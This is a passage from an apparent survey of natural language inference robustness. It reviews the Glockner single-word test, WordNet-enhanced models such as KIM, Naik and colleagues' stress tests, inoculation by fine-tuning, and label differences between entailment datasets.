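| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% | 60.1% |

All three models lose 22 to 33 points on a test that people find easier. Adding MultiNLI to the training data recovers 6 to 14 of those points, which Glockner and colleagues attribute to having almost twice as much data. Adding SciTail makes little difference, and they suspect that it's too unlike the other datasets. Simpler explanations are that SciTail has only 27,026 pairs, about 5% of SNLI's size, and that its only labels are entailment and neutral, so a model can't learn from it which words contradict each other.

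### Which words the models confuse

Pretrained embeddings give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. "Mexico" and "Peru" fit into many of the same sentences, so their vectors are close, even though "a man is in Mexico" contradicts "a man is in Peru". Glockner and colleagues grouped the contradictions by the cosine similarity between the original word and its replacement (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) and measured the accuracy of Decomposable Attention, which keeps its embeddings fixed during training.

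| Similarity of the two words | Accuracy of Decomposable Attention |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 42.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20.2% |

ESIM updates its word embeddings during training. If many training contradictions have "red" in the premise and "blue" in the hypothesis, training can reduce the loss by changing the vectors of these words so that they signal a contradiction. Glockner and colleagues therefore counted how often each pair of words occurs this way in SNLI's training contradictions.

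| Training contradictions with the pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

ESIM can learn that two words exclude each other, and a few examples help a lot. Glockner and colleagues still call this a very inefficient way to learn simple facts about words. A list of 100 countries contains 4,950 pairs, and a dataset of photo captions will never cover most of them.

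Both tables show only correlations. Colors are frequent in photo captions, but they may be easy for some other reason, and Glockner and colleagues didn't test this by removing word pairs from the training set and retraining. Similarity also can't fully explain Decomposable Attention's errors, because the model gets more than half of the pairs wrong even in the least similar group.

Word overlap probably accounts for much of the rest. Premise and hypothesis share all but one word, and in SNLI such heavy overlap usually means entailment. ESIM scores 99.7% on the synonym category, which Glockner and colleagues attribute to overlap rather than to any knowledge of synonyms. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports results by label for another ESIM trained on SNLI. That model recognized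 99.4% of the entailments, but only 22.6% of the pairs it labeled as entailment were correct. It therefore answered "entailment" about 4,300 times on a test with 982 entailments. ESIM seems to give that answer unless it has learned that the two words are incompatible.

The breakdown by Li and colleagues also implies a total accuracy of about 53% for their ESIM, 13 points below the figure in the table. The two models share an architecture and training data, so the difference must come from the random seed or details of the training setup. As with the HANS scores of the 100 BERTs, a single figure on this test is only a rough estimate.

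### Adding a dictionary of word relations

WordNet is a database that records which English words are synonyms or antonyms, and which are more general or more specific than others. Glockner and colleagues wrote a rule that looks up the original word and its replacement in WordNet. It outputs "entailment" if the two are synonyms or the replacement is more general, "neutral" if the replacement is more specific, and "contradiction" if they are antonyms or share a more general term within two steps. If WordNet has no relation for the pair, the rule gives no usable answer, which counts as an error. The rule needs no training and scores 85.8%.

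KIM combines WordNet with a neural network. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, started from ESIM and gave it five numbers for every premise word i and hypothesis word j. Three of them are 1 or 0 and record whether the words are synonyms, antonyms or "co-hyponyms", different words under the same general term, like "dog" and "wolf". The other two record whether one word is more general than the other, with the value

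1 − n/8

where n is the number of steps between them in WordNet's hierarchy. "Dog" and "canid" are one step apart and get 0.875, while "dog" and "carnivore" get 0.75. Beyond eight steps, the value is 0.

These five numbers form a vector rᵢⱼ, which KIM uses in three places. ESIM decides which words to match by multiplying their vectors aᵢ and bⱼ, and KIM adds a constant λ if WordNet relates the words in any of the five ways:

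eᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ + λ · 1(rᵢⱼ ≠ 0)

KIM then passes rᵢⱼ to the layer that compares matched words, so this layer receives both the match between "wheat" and "corn" and the information that they are different cereals. Finally, KIM gives more weight to related words when it combines the comparisons into a decision about the whole sentence.

Chen and colleagues tested each of these uses separately. With about 4,000 training pairs, ESIM scored 62.4% on SNLI, and all three uses together raised this to 72.6%. With more training data, only the second use still helped significantly. On the full training set, KIM scored 88.6% and ESIM scored 88.0%.

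KIM, which uses WordNet, scores 83.5% on the new test, almost 18 points more than ESIM, even though WordNet seemed to help very little on SNLI's in-distribution test. These results suggest that SNLI's own test rarely requires knowledge about words that its training set doesn't already provide.

The totals don't show the large differences between categories. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports results for InferSent, which encodes the two sentences separately and gets the same total as ESIM.

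| Category | Example | Pairs | ESIM | InferSent | KIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | red / blue | 699 | 96.1% | 90.6% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Antonyms | loves / dislikes | 1,147 | 70.4% | 51.6% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Drinks | lemonade / beer | 731 | 63.7% | 85.1% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Nationalities | Greek / Italian | 755 | 35.9% | 47.3% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Countries | Mexico / Peru | 613 | 25.4% | 77.2% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
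| Ordinals | fifth / 16th | 663 | 21.0% | 7.4% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets | Mars / Venus | 60 | 3.3% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Synonyms | happy / joyful | 894 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 92.1% | 70.5% |
| All 14 categories | | 8,193 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

ESIM and InferSent fail on different words. They differ most on countries and planets, perhaps because ESIM's attention treats words with similar vectors as a match, but nobody has isolated the cause.

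KIM gets only 5.0% of the planet pairs right, while the simple rule gets all of them right using the same database, WordNet. A network with access to WordNet evidently doesn't always use it. Li and colleagues found cases where WordNet had the relation, such as "North" and "South" before "Korean", but KIM's attention didn't focus enough on the two words. In other cases WordNet lacks the relation. It has no entry relating "sun-lit" to "moon-lit", a pair that BERT got right and KIM got wrong.

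Researchers went on to combine such databases with pretrained models. *ExBERT* (Gajbhiye, Al Moubayed and Bradley, 2021) uses BERT's word representations to retrieve related facts from knowledge graphs and feeds them back into the model. The gains have been uneven. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) compares several knowledge sources and finds that combining them doesn't reliably combine their strengths. The combination with the best accuracy on the standard dataset had the worst results on a set of stress tests.

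### Seven contradictions for every entailment

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. A program that ignores its input and always answers "contradiction" therefore scores

7,164 / 8,193 = 87.4%

This is higher than the score of every system that Glockner and colleagues tested, including KIM and the WordNet rule, and less than seven points below the human estimate. The imbalance results from the method, since a word like "lemonade" has few synonyms but excludes every other drink on the list.

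Glockner and colleagues warn in a footnote that their test set's bias towards contradiction makes it unsuitable for training or for use as the main test. They recommend using it to supplement the SNLI test set.

The main finding holds even though most of the test examples are contradictions. The three neural models were trained on SNLI, where the labels are balanced, so the training labels didn't favour contradiction. If anything, the models leaned towards entailment. The similarity and frequency tables cover only contradictions, so the label balance can't explain the trends in them.

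The ranking of systems is less reliable, because a model could rise in it just by answering "contradiction" for every unfamiliar pair of words. Averaging the accuracy on the synonym category, which is mostly entailment, with the accuracy on the other thirteen categories combined helps check for this, since a constant answer then gets about 50%. Calculated from the published category results, this average is 87.3% for KIM, 80.5% for ESIM, 79.1% for the WordNet rule, 72.7% for the Residual-Stacked-Encoder and 71.9% for Decomposable Attention. KIM still leads, but the rule falls slightly behind ESIM. It's better to report entailments and contradictions separately, because the average still rewards ESIM for getting nearly full marks on synonyms just by following word overlap.

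The entailment pairs are also narrower than the method suggests. Li and colleagues checked all 982 and found that 950 were paraphrases, in which each sentence entails the other. The set therefore barely tests one-way entailment, such as the inference from "dog" to "animal". The other 32 pairs allow a small test, because swapping the two sentences should remove the entailment. After the swap, accuracy measured against the original label fell by 97 points for BERT, as it should, but by only 25 points for ESIM.

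Some labels are inconsistent too. One premise describes a woman at a market surrounded by onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans "and many other things". The label is neutral when "carrots" replaces "tomatoes" but contradiction when "pumpkins" does.

### Later models and harder tests

The BERT model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on SNLI recognised 98% of the entailments and 93% of the contradictions. It can't have done this by favouring one label, so its gain over ESIM reflects what it learned about how the words relate. The first GPT model, fine-tuned on the same data, recognised only 73% of the contradictions. Many of its mistakes, roughly 1,800, were "neutral" answers, on a test with 47 neutral pairs. "Neutral" would often be defensible without SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same event.

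In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and two of MT-DNN on MultiNLI. MT-DNN is BERT with additional training on nine language tasks. The table compares each model's accuracy on the single-word test with its accuracy on the HANS items where the overlap rule fails.

| Model | Single-word test | HANS overlap items where the rule fails |
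|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 92.2% | 54.7% |
| MT-DNN base | 92.9% | 73.0% |
| BERT large | 94.2% | 83.4% |
| MT-DNN large | 94.8% | 88.1% |

The two larger models match the human estimate on the single-word test, and all four are within three points of each other. On the HANS items, they are up to 33 points apart. Chien and Kalita credit pretraining on a large and varied body of text, which presumably exposes a model to far more facts about countries and drinks than SNLI's captions do. The single-word test still separates the older recurrent models from BERT, but it is of little use for judging which encoder is better. The best model in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) reached 97.9% on the single-word test.

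Some researchers use the set as part of a broader test. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) merges it with the antonym test that Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built for *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*.

Models that score highly on this set may still fail at other inferences from one word to another. Verbs are harder than drinks or colors because their meaning depends more on context. Running a company means leading it, but running software doesn't. *SherLIiC* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2019) contains 3,985 pairs of relations between named entities, a third of them entailments. Schmitt and Schütze chose pairs whose relations are statistically associated, so similarity alone helps little in recognizing entailments. For example, "ruler" and "dictator" are closely related, but "dictator" entails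 "ruler" and not the reverse. ESIM, trained on MultiNLI, got an F1 of 0.531 for recognizing entailments, compared with 0.499 for always answering "yes".

Pretraining helped here too, but much less than on the single-word test. In *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context*, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT, on over 4,000 examples from another collection of verb pairs. Even on held-out pairs from that same collection, its best F1 was only 76.7%.

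The more recent *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) avoids contradictions between the old word and the new one by replacing a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis with the same new word in each. If both sentences mention a girl, both get the same new noun. The label and the word overlap stay the same, so a model can still use the overlap cue. Masked language models generate the replacements, and a filter keeps only those that the language model gives a higher probability in the sentence than the original word.

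Each original item has at least 20 variants. Fine-tuned models score about as well on individual variants as on the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts an item as correct only if the model gets a minimum share of its variants right. Scores fall substantially as they raise that share, both for fine-tuned models and for two prompted ones, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. Verb changes are harder for the models than noun or adjective changes.

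## Entailment stress tests built from observed errors

Naik and colleagues started from a model's actual mistakes, whereas Glockner and colleagues had built a test of their suspicion that models know too little about words. Naik and colleagues took the best single sentence encoder on MultiNLI at the time, a stack of recurrent networks by Nie and Bansal. They sampled 100 of its errors from each of the matched and mismatched development sets, read them, and sorted them by likely cause.

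| Likely cause | Matched | Mismatched | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29% | 28% | Many shared words lead to "entailment", very few to "neutral" |
| Negation | 13% | 12% | "No" or "not" leads to "contradiction" |
| Real-world knowledge | 12% | 14% | The label depends on a fact outside the text |
| Ambiguity | 6% | 8% | People can't settle the label either |
| Antonymy | 5% | 4% | The model misses that two words are opposites |
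| Numerical reasoning | 4% | 4% | The model mishandles a quantity |
| Length mismatch | 3% | 6% | A long premise distracts from the relevant part |
| Grammaticality | 3% | 4% | A sentence has a misspelling or bad grammar |
| Unknown | 26% | 20% | No visible cause |

In one negation error, the premise is that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* "dwindles", and the hypothesis is that the show is "no longer enthusiastically attended". The model predicted "contradiction", presumably because of the "no". These diagnoses are educated guesses. Because the sample contains only errors, it can't show how often the model handles "no" correctly.

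Six of the error categories became tests. The others were left out because real-world knowledge was too hard to turn into a large dataset without human writers, ambiguous items have no fair answer, and the "unknown" category gives no basis for a test. The six cover 57% of the matched errors, with overlap and negation alone making up 42%. Schlegel and colleagues credit Naik and colleagues with introducing the term "stress test" for this kind of evaluation. In engineering, the term means running a system beyond its normal load to find where it breaks.

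### How the tests work

Two of the six are "competence tests", which require some knowledge or reasoning. For the antonym test, a program estimated the sense of each noun and adjective in MultiNLI's development set from its context and replaced the word with an antonym from WordNet. The original sentence became the premise and the altered one the hypothesis. For example, "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure" is paired with the same sentence ending in "success". This gave 1,561 matched and 1,734 mismatched pairs, all labeled contradiction.

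MultiNLI has few sentences with quantities, so the premises for the number test come from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems. Whole problems would be too hard for a general entailment model. Naik and colleagues therefore split the simpler ones into sentences and kept 2,500 that contain a number and a named person, place or organization. In one of them, Tim has 350 pounds of cement. Three rules produce the pairs:

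- For entailment, change the number and put "more than" or "less than" in front of it so that the sentence stays true ("Tim has less than 750 pounds").
- For contradiction, either change the number and add nothing, or keep the number and add "more than" or "less than" ("Tim has less than 350 pounds").
- For neutral, swap the two sentences of an entailment pair. If Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

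The result is 7,596 pairs, a third of them for each label.

The three "distraction tests" add a tautology, a statement that is always true, to MultiNLI items. The overlap test adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true" there. The length test adds "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise. For example, the overlap test pairs the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" with the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true".

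The label should survive this change. Write p for the premise, h for the hypothesis and T for the tautology. Since T is always true, "h and T" is true exactly when h is:

h ∧ T ≡ h

If T is a tautology, then h ∧ T is logically equivalent to the hypothesis h, and p ∧ T is equivalent to the premise p. Adding T to either one therefore doesn't change the pair's label, whether it is entailment, contradiction or neutral.

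Despite its name, the overlap test lowers the overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, because it adds words to the hypothesis that the premise doesn't contain. It therefore covers only the errors where too few shared words lead a model to predict "neutral". HANS later covered the errors where high overlap leads a model to predict "entailment".

The last test is a "noise test", in which a program misspells one word of the hypothesis. The program either swaps two neighboring letters ("teh" for "the") or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard ("ordets" for "orders").

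### Six models under stress

Naik and colleagues tested four published models and two simple baselines. All six turn each sentence into a vector and compare the two vectors. The table shows accuracy in percent on the matched version of each test, except for the numbers test, which has only one version.

| Model | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
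| Nie and Bansal's encoder | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Gated-attention ensemble | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Bag-of-words baseline | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

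Every model loses accuracy on every test. The best model on MultiNLI comes last on the number, word overlap, negation and spelling tests, behind even a baseline that ignores word order. The tests were designed around this model's mistakes, so its low scores are weak evidence that better MultiNLI models are more brittle. The ensemble, which is almost as good on MultiNLI, has the best score on all three distraction tests and on spelling.

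The lowest scores are on antonyms and numbers, which caused few of the observed errors. Nie and Bansal's model is wrong on about 26% of MultiNLI, and antonyms account for about 5% of those errors, so they lower its accuracy there by a little over one point, though that estimate rests on only five sentences. Still, a very low score on a stress test doesn't mean that the weakness matters much on the original dataset.

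### Reading the antonym and number scores

Naik and colleagues give 33% as the random baseline for all the tests, but this is a poor reference point for antonyms. Every correct label in the antonym test is contradiction, so a model's score is how often it answers "contradiction", and a model that always gives the same answer scores either 100% or 0%. RiverCorners scores 36.4% and the ensemble 11.6%. RiverCorners may be better at recognizing antonyms, or it may just rely less on word overlap. The test has no synonym pairs, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

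The errors suggest some word knowledge. RiverCorners and the ensemble were both right on 171 items, which use 84 different antonym pairs, and 89.8% of those pairs occur in contradictions in the training data. They were both wrong on 982 items, which use 617 different pairs, and 57.2% of those pairs occur there. ESIM showed a similar dependence on training examples in the single-word test of Glockner and colleagues. But seeing a pair in training isn't always enough, since more than half of the pairs that RiverCorners and the ensemble both missed had appeared there.

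The labels in the number test are balanced, so giving the same answer every time scores 33%. All six models score lower, so their errors must be systematic. Word overlap again biases the models towards "entailment", which is wrong for two thirds of the pairs. Wrong "entailment" answers make up 78.3% of the 4,337 errors shared by the best and worst models on this test. Most of the rest are true entailments that the models label as contradictions because of "more than" or "less than". Naik and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI's workers often used these phrases to write false sentences.

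Small differences on the number test aren't worth much. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained the smaller BERT ten times with different random seeds. Its mean score on this test was 39.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with 0.24 on matched MultiNLI. To find the source of the spread, they split the variance in two. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't. Over many seeds, with N items,

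Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term is the variance that would remain if the items were independent, and alone it gives a standard deviation of only 0.33 points. Nearly all the variance comes from the second term, because a model tends to get items generated by the same rule right or wrong together. By this measure, the 7,596 items give an estimate of BERT's score about as precise as 60 independent items would. ESIM's score varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, but even that much variation makes the difference between InferSent's 28.8% and the ensemble's 30.3% hard to interpret.

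### What the tautologies do

Naik and colleagues expected "and false is not true" to produce false contradictions, since "not" is a cue for that label. False contradictions did not increase, but all four published models produced more false neutrals. The overlap test had the same effect. For InferSent, false neutrals made up 34.7% of the errors on ordinary MultiNLI and 86.3% on the overlap test.

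Comparing the two tests roughly shows the effect of "not". Models score 3 to 10 points lower with "and false is not true" than with "and true is true", but "and true is true" already accounts for at least half of each model's total drop. So the negation test mostly measures how models react to extra words in the hypothesis.

Naik and colleagues attribute this reaction to the lower overlap, which makes the models default to "neutral", but a later experiment complicates that explanation. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) repeated the tautology up to five times in the hypothesis. The pretrained encoder XLNet lost about 20% of its accuracy with one copy, but each further copy brought some of it back, until the score was almost as high as on unaltered items. If low overlap were the only cause,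 more copies should have lowered accuracy further. Perhaps XLNet treats a single copy as a new claim that the premise doesn't support, but treats five as noise. XLNet may also simply differ from the older models.

### Odd sentences and wrong labels

One objection to these tests is that they penalize models for making a sensible prediction on strange input, since nobody writes "and true is true". Readers normally assume that a writer had a reason for adding a clause. Treating an addition as new information is also reasonable for a model trained on MultiNLI, because workers often made neutral hypotheses by adding something.

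Naik and colleagues had three annotators label pairs from the overlap and length tests to check whether people have the same trouble. The annotators matched the gold labels 91% of the time on overlap and 85% on length, which Naik and colleagues consider similar to the agreement on MultiNLI itself. The models scored 47% to 58% on overlap and 48% to 64% on length, so people handle the odd sentences far better. The comparison slightly favors people, though, because an annotator who sees the same ending on item after item can quickly learn to skip it, while a model with fixed weights can't. Naik and colleagues give no agreement figures for negation or spelling.

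A program assigned the labels in the competence tests, and some are wrong. In samples of 100 pairs, at least two of three annotators agreed with the label on 86% of the antonym pairs and 91% of the number pairs. One mislabeled antonym example pairs "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" with the same words ending in "no", which is labeled a contradiction but isn't one. A model that labeled every pair as people do would score about 86% on antonyms. Wrong labels can't explain a score as low as 15.1%, but they matter for high-scoring models.

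Naik and colleagues also retrained two models after adding a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" in the hypothesis. The BiLSTM baseline rose from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test and kept its MultiNLI accuracy of 70.2%. But when they replaced the phrase in the test with "and green is not red", it scored 49.0%, because it had learned to ignore one phrase rather than tautologies in general. Nie and Bansal's model reached only 49.3% on the negation test and dropped from 74.2% to 66.6% on MultiNLI.

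### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on a stress test may mean that the training data didn't cover what the test measures, or that the model can't learn it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart by fine-tuning the model on a small part of the challenge set.

They start with a model trained on the original dataset and measure the gap between its scores on the original and challenge tests. Then they continue training it on at most 1,000 challenge examples, until accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the data. Finally, they measure both scores again, using challenge examples that the model hasn't seen.

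If the gap closes and the original score doesn't drop, Liu and colleagues conclude that the original dataset lacked diversity. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model, which can't adapt even with some exposure. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict, for example because their label frequencies or artifacts differ.

They applied this to five of the stress tests, using ESIM and Decomposable Attention models trained on MultiNLI. They also used BiDAF and QANet to apply it to Adversarial SQuAD, in which Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages.

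| Challenge set | Gap after fine-tuning | Score on original dataset | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Almost closed; ESIM needs 100 examples to close over 90% | Stays high | Gap in the data |
| Negation | Same | Stays high | Gap in the data |
| Spelling | Barely changes | Unchanged | Weakness of the model |
| Length | Barely changes | Unchanged | Weakness of the model |
| Numbers | Closed, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for Decomposable Attention | Falls substantially | Mismatch between datasets |
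| Adversarial SQuAD | BiDAF closes over 60% with 400 examples | Falls, by 7% for BiDAF | Mismatch between datasets |

ESIM's score on the length test was initially only 2.5% below its original score, so there was little weakness to repair.

The number result is more surprising, because Naik and colleagues had concluded that models can't reason about quantities, and nobody learns arithmetic from 100 sentences. Liu and colleagues found that a program can solve most of the test without looking at the numbers. Following the construction rules above, it would work like this:

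1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the premise contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. If only the hypothesis contains one, answer "entailment".

Liu and colleagues list the same rules with premise and hypothesis swapped, so one of the two papers must have reversed them. Either way, the rules label 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs (82%) correctly, so the test is much narrower than its name suggests. ESIM could have learned similar rules from 100 examples, and relying on them would lower its accuracy on MultiNLI, where these phrases don't predict the label in this way.

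Adversarial SQuAD has a similar shortcut, because the distracting sentence always comes last in the passage and a model can learn to ignore it by position. Jia and Liang had already seen models do this when trained on such passages. In ordinary SQuAD, the last sentence may contain the answer, which would explain why the original score falls. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) argues that the follow-up analysis had focused on entailment, and proposes changes to the method for question answering.

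Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test, because fine-tuning on it would just teach a model to answer "contradiction" every time.

### How far the three readings hold

Closing the gap shows that a model can adapt to a challenge set, but not that it has learned the underlying skill. The BiLSTM that failed on "green is not red" had also closed its gap. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) examined this more carefully in *Diversify Your Datasets* by making the fine-tuning and test examples differ in one respect at a time.

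Rozen and colleagues generated sentence pairs such as "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" and "My marriage lasted more than 2 years", using numbers from 2 to 999. BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 39.8% on these pairs, and only 1.7% on the neutral ones. After fine-tuning on 10,000 such examples it seemed to have learned the task, and after 100,000 it was nearly perfect. By the logic of inoculation, this meant the low scores came from a gap in MultiNLI. But when Rozen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT only on pairs with numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, it stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They conclude that BERT mostly memorized which number in a pair is larger, and that this is a weakness of the model.

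That fits the narrow range, which has only 190 pairs of different numbers. It fits the wide range less well. There are almost 500,000 pairs of different numbers between 2 and 999, so unless some came up far more often than others, 100,000 examples can't have covered most of them. BERT may learn to compare numbers across a range it has seen and still fail on a new one. In that case, the failure comes partly from a gap in the data and partly from a weakness of the model.

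Rozen and colleagues got a different result for sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". How well BERT generalized seemed to depend on what changed between training and testing. It handled new verbs fairly well, but it did worse on complex sentences when trained on simple ones than when trained on complex ones.

The spelling result remains better evidence of a weakness in the older models. Liu and colleagues added a component to ESIM that processes words letter by letter, and the model still didn't adapt. Aspillaga and colleagues found that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet lose only 2 to 7 points on the matched spelling and length tests without any inoculation. But these encoders were trained on far more text, probably including many misspellings, so the older models' weakness may partly have been a lack of other training data.

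A drop in the original score is also ambiguous, because it depends on how the experimenters choose among training runs. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the run with the best challenge score, which favors runs that lose accuracy on the original task. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, instead chose the run with the best combined score on the original and new tasks. They tested eight kinds of generated logic problems. One problem states that John is taller than Gordon and Erik, which leaves open whether Erik is taller than Gordon. With at most a few thousand examples of each kind, a BERT-based model mastered all eight kinds and kept its accuracy on the standard datasets. Some other models lost accuracy on those datasets when they learned comparatives.

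A stronger encoder doesn't always remove the conflict. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a large RoBERTa model judges whether a sentence follows from a table. After inoculation by fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples, the model did better on altered test items and worse on the original ones.

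## Transfer between entailment datasets

Moving a model from one entailment dataset to another changes many things at once, unlike a stress test, which changes sentences in one known way. Different people chose the texts, produced the hypotheses and decided what the labels mean. A model may do badly on the new dataset because it can't make the inferences, or because "neutral" means something different there.

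### What differs between the datasets

| Dataset | Premise | Hypothesis | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo caption | A worker wrote it to fit a label | Three |
| MultiNLI | Sentence from one of ten genres | Same | Three |
| SICK | Description of a photo or video | A program helped to construct it | Three |
| RTE | Short text | Often based on the output of a language system | Two, later three |
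| SciTail | Sentence from the web | An exam question joined to its answer | Entailment and neutral |
| ANLI | Passage of several sentences | A worker wrote it to fit a label and fool a model | Three |

SNLI's captions contain very little language about opinions, duties or possibilities. Williams and colleagues found modal verbs such as "should" in 28% of MultiNLI's development pairs but in fewer than 1% of SNLI's. Verbs of belief such as "know" appeared in 19% and under 1%, and negation in 31% and 5%. They also trained a simple bag-of-words model separately on each MultiNLI genre and on an SNLI sample of about the same size. On every MultiNLI genre, the SNLI model did worse than every model trained on MultiNLI, and because the training sets were similar in size, the cause was the captions rather than a shortage of pairs.

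Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) built *SCITAIL* from text that was not written for an entailment dataset. They turned school science questions and their correct answers into statements, such as "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes", and searched a large collection of web text for premises. Five workers judged whether each web sentence fully supported the statement, partly supported it or was unrelated. Khot and colleagues labeled full support as entailment and unrelated sentences as neutral, and dropped partial cases and any pair on which fewer than four workers agreed. One neutral premise is an instruction to cut plant stems and insert them into tubing in a pan of water. It mentions stems, tubing and water but doesn't explain how plants move water.

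SciTail has no contradiction label because a pilot produced hardly any examples. Contradictions seem to be rare unless people are asked to write them. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) found that they made up between 9% and 20% of the pairs in six of the RTE sets, while in SNLI they are a third by design. When an SNLI-trained model predicts "contradiction" on SciTail, the prediction is an error unless the scorer counts it as neutral. Khot and colleagues tried training on SNLI and saw no improvement.

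### The president in Alabama and Mississippi

Glockner and colleagues give an example similar to Bowman and colleagues' two sinking boats. The premise is "The president visited Alabama" and the hypothesis is "The president visited Mississippi". SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event, and one visit can't be to two states, so the pair is a contradiction. Traditional RTE rules allow for two separate trips, so the pair is neutral.

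A model that reads only the two sentences can't reliably match both labels, even if it answers at random. If it answers "contradiction" with probability q and "neutral" with probability r, its expected accuracy on this pair is q under SNLI's rule and r under the RTE rule, and q + r can't exceed 1. Suppose two test sets, one labelled under each rule, share a group of such pairs that makes up 10% of each set. The model's expected error rates on the two sets then add up to at least 10%. However capable the model is, if its expected accuracy is 98% on one set, it can be at most 92% on the other.

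A model can learn which rule applies from an instruction or from a few labeled examples from the target dataset. It may also infer the rule from the style of the sentences, if it has trained on both kinds and learned that captions go with the same-event assumption. Training only on SNLI does not teach a model that there is another rule.

Neither rule is obviously right. Bowman and colleagues point out that without the same-event assumption, only sweeping statements can contradict each other. With that assumption, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since no single event fits both. They avoided most such cases by having workers write about a single photo.

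The RTE rule is also less strict than the Alabama example suggests. The early RTE sets only distinguished entailment from everything else, so whether the president made one trip or two didn't affect the label. When de Marneffe and colleagues added contradiction as a third label, they required both texts to concern the same event but let annotators judge this from context. They treat "President Kennedy was assassinated in Texas" and "Kennedy's murder occurred in Washington" as a contradiction because Kennedy was killed only once. Two reports of Iraqi soldiers dying in attacks on convoys near different towns don't contradict each other, because such attacks were frequent. Presidents visit many states, so the Alabama pair would presumably stay neutral. Annotators, and any model meant to match them, therefore have to know how often such events happen.

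### Telling the two kinds of error apart

Merging neutral and contradiction into "not entailment" removes the conflict over Alabama. If a model still loses as much accuracy after the merge, the distinction between those two labels didn't cause the loss. The merge doesn't help when an assumption about reference decides between entailment and non-entailment. For example, Bowman and colleagues mention "A tourist visited New York" and "A tourist visited the city", which is an entailment if "the city" is New York and neutral if it may be another city.

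Bowman and colleagues tested transfer from SNLI to SICK, both with and without further training on SICK's labels. Their recurrent network scored 46.7% on SICK after training only on SNLI. It labeled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, as one would expect from a model that treats both sentences as describing the same event. They suspected subtle differences in how the two projects had presented the labelling task. When they continued training the same network on SICK's training set of about 4,500 pairs, it reached 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for a network trained on SICK alone.

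So the network had learned something from SNLI that was useful for SICK, even though the direct score was very low. Differences in the labelling rule and label frequencies probably caused much of the lost accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how much, because the network also learned from the 4,500 pairs what SICK's sentences look like, including some spurious patterns from their partly automatic construction.

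### Six models on three datasets

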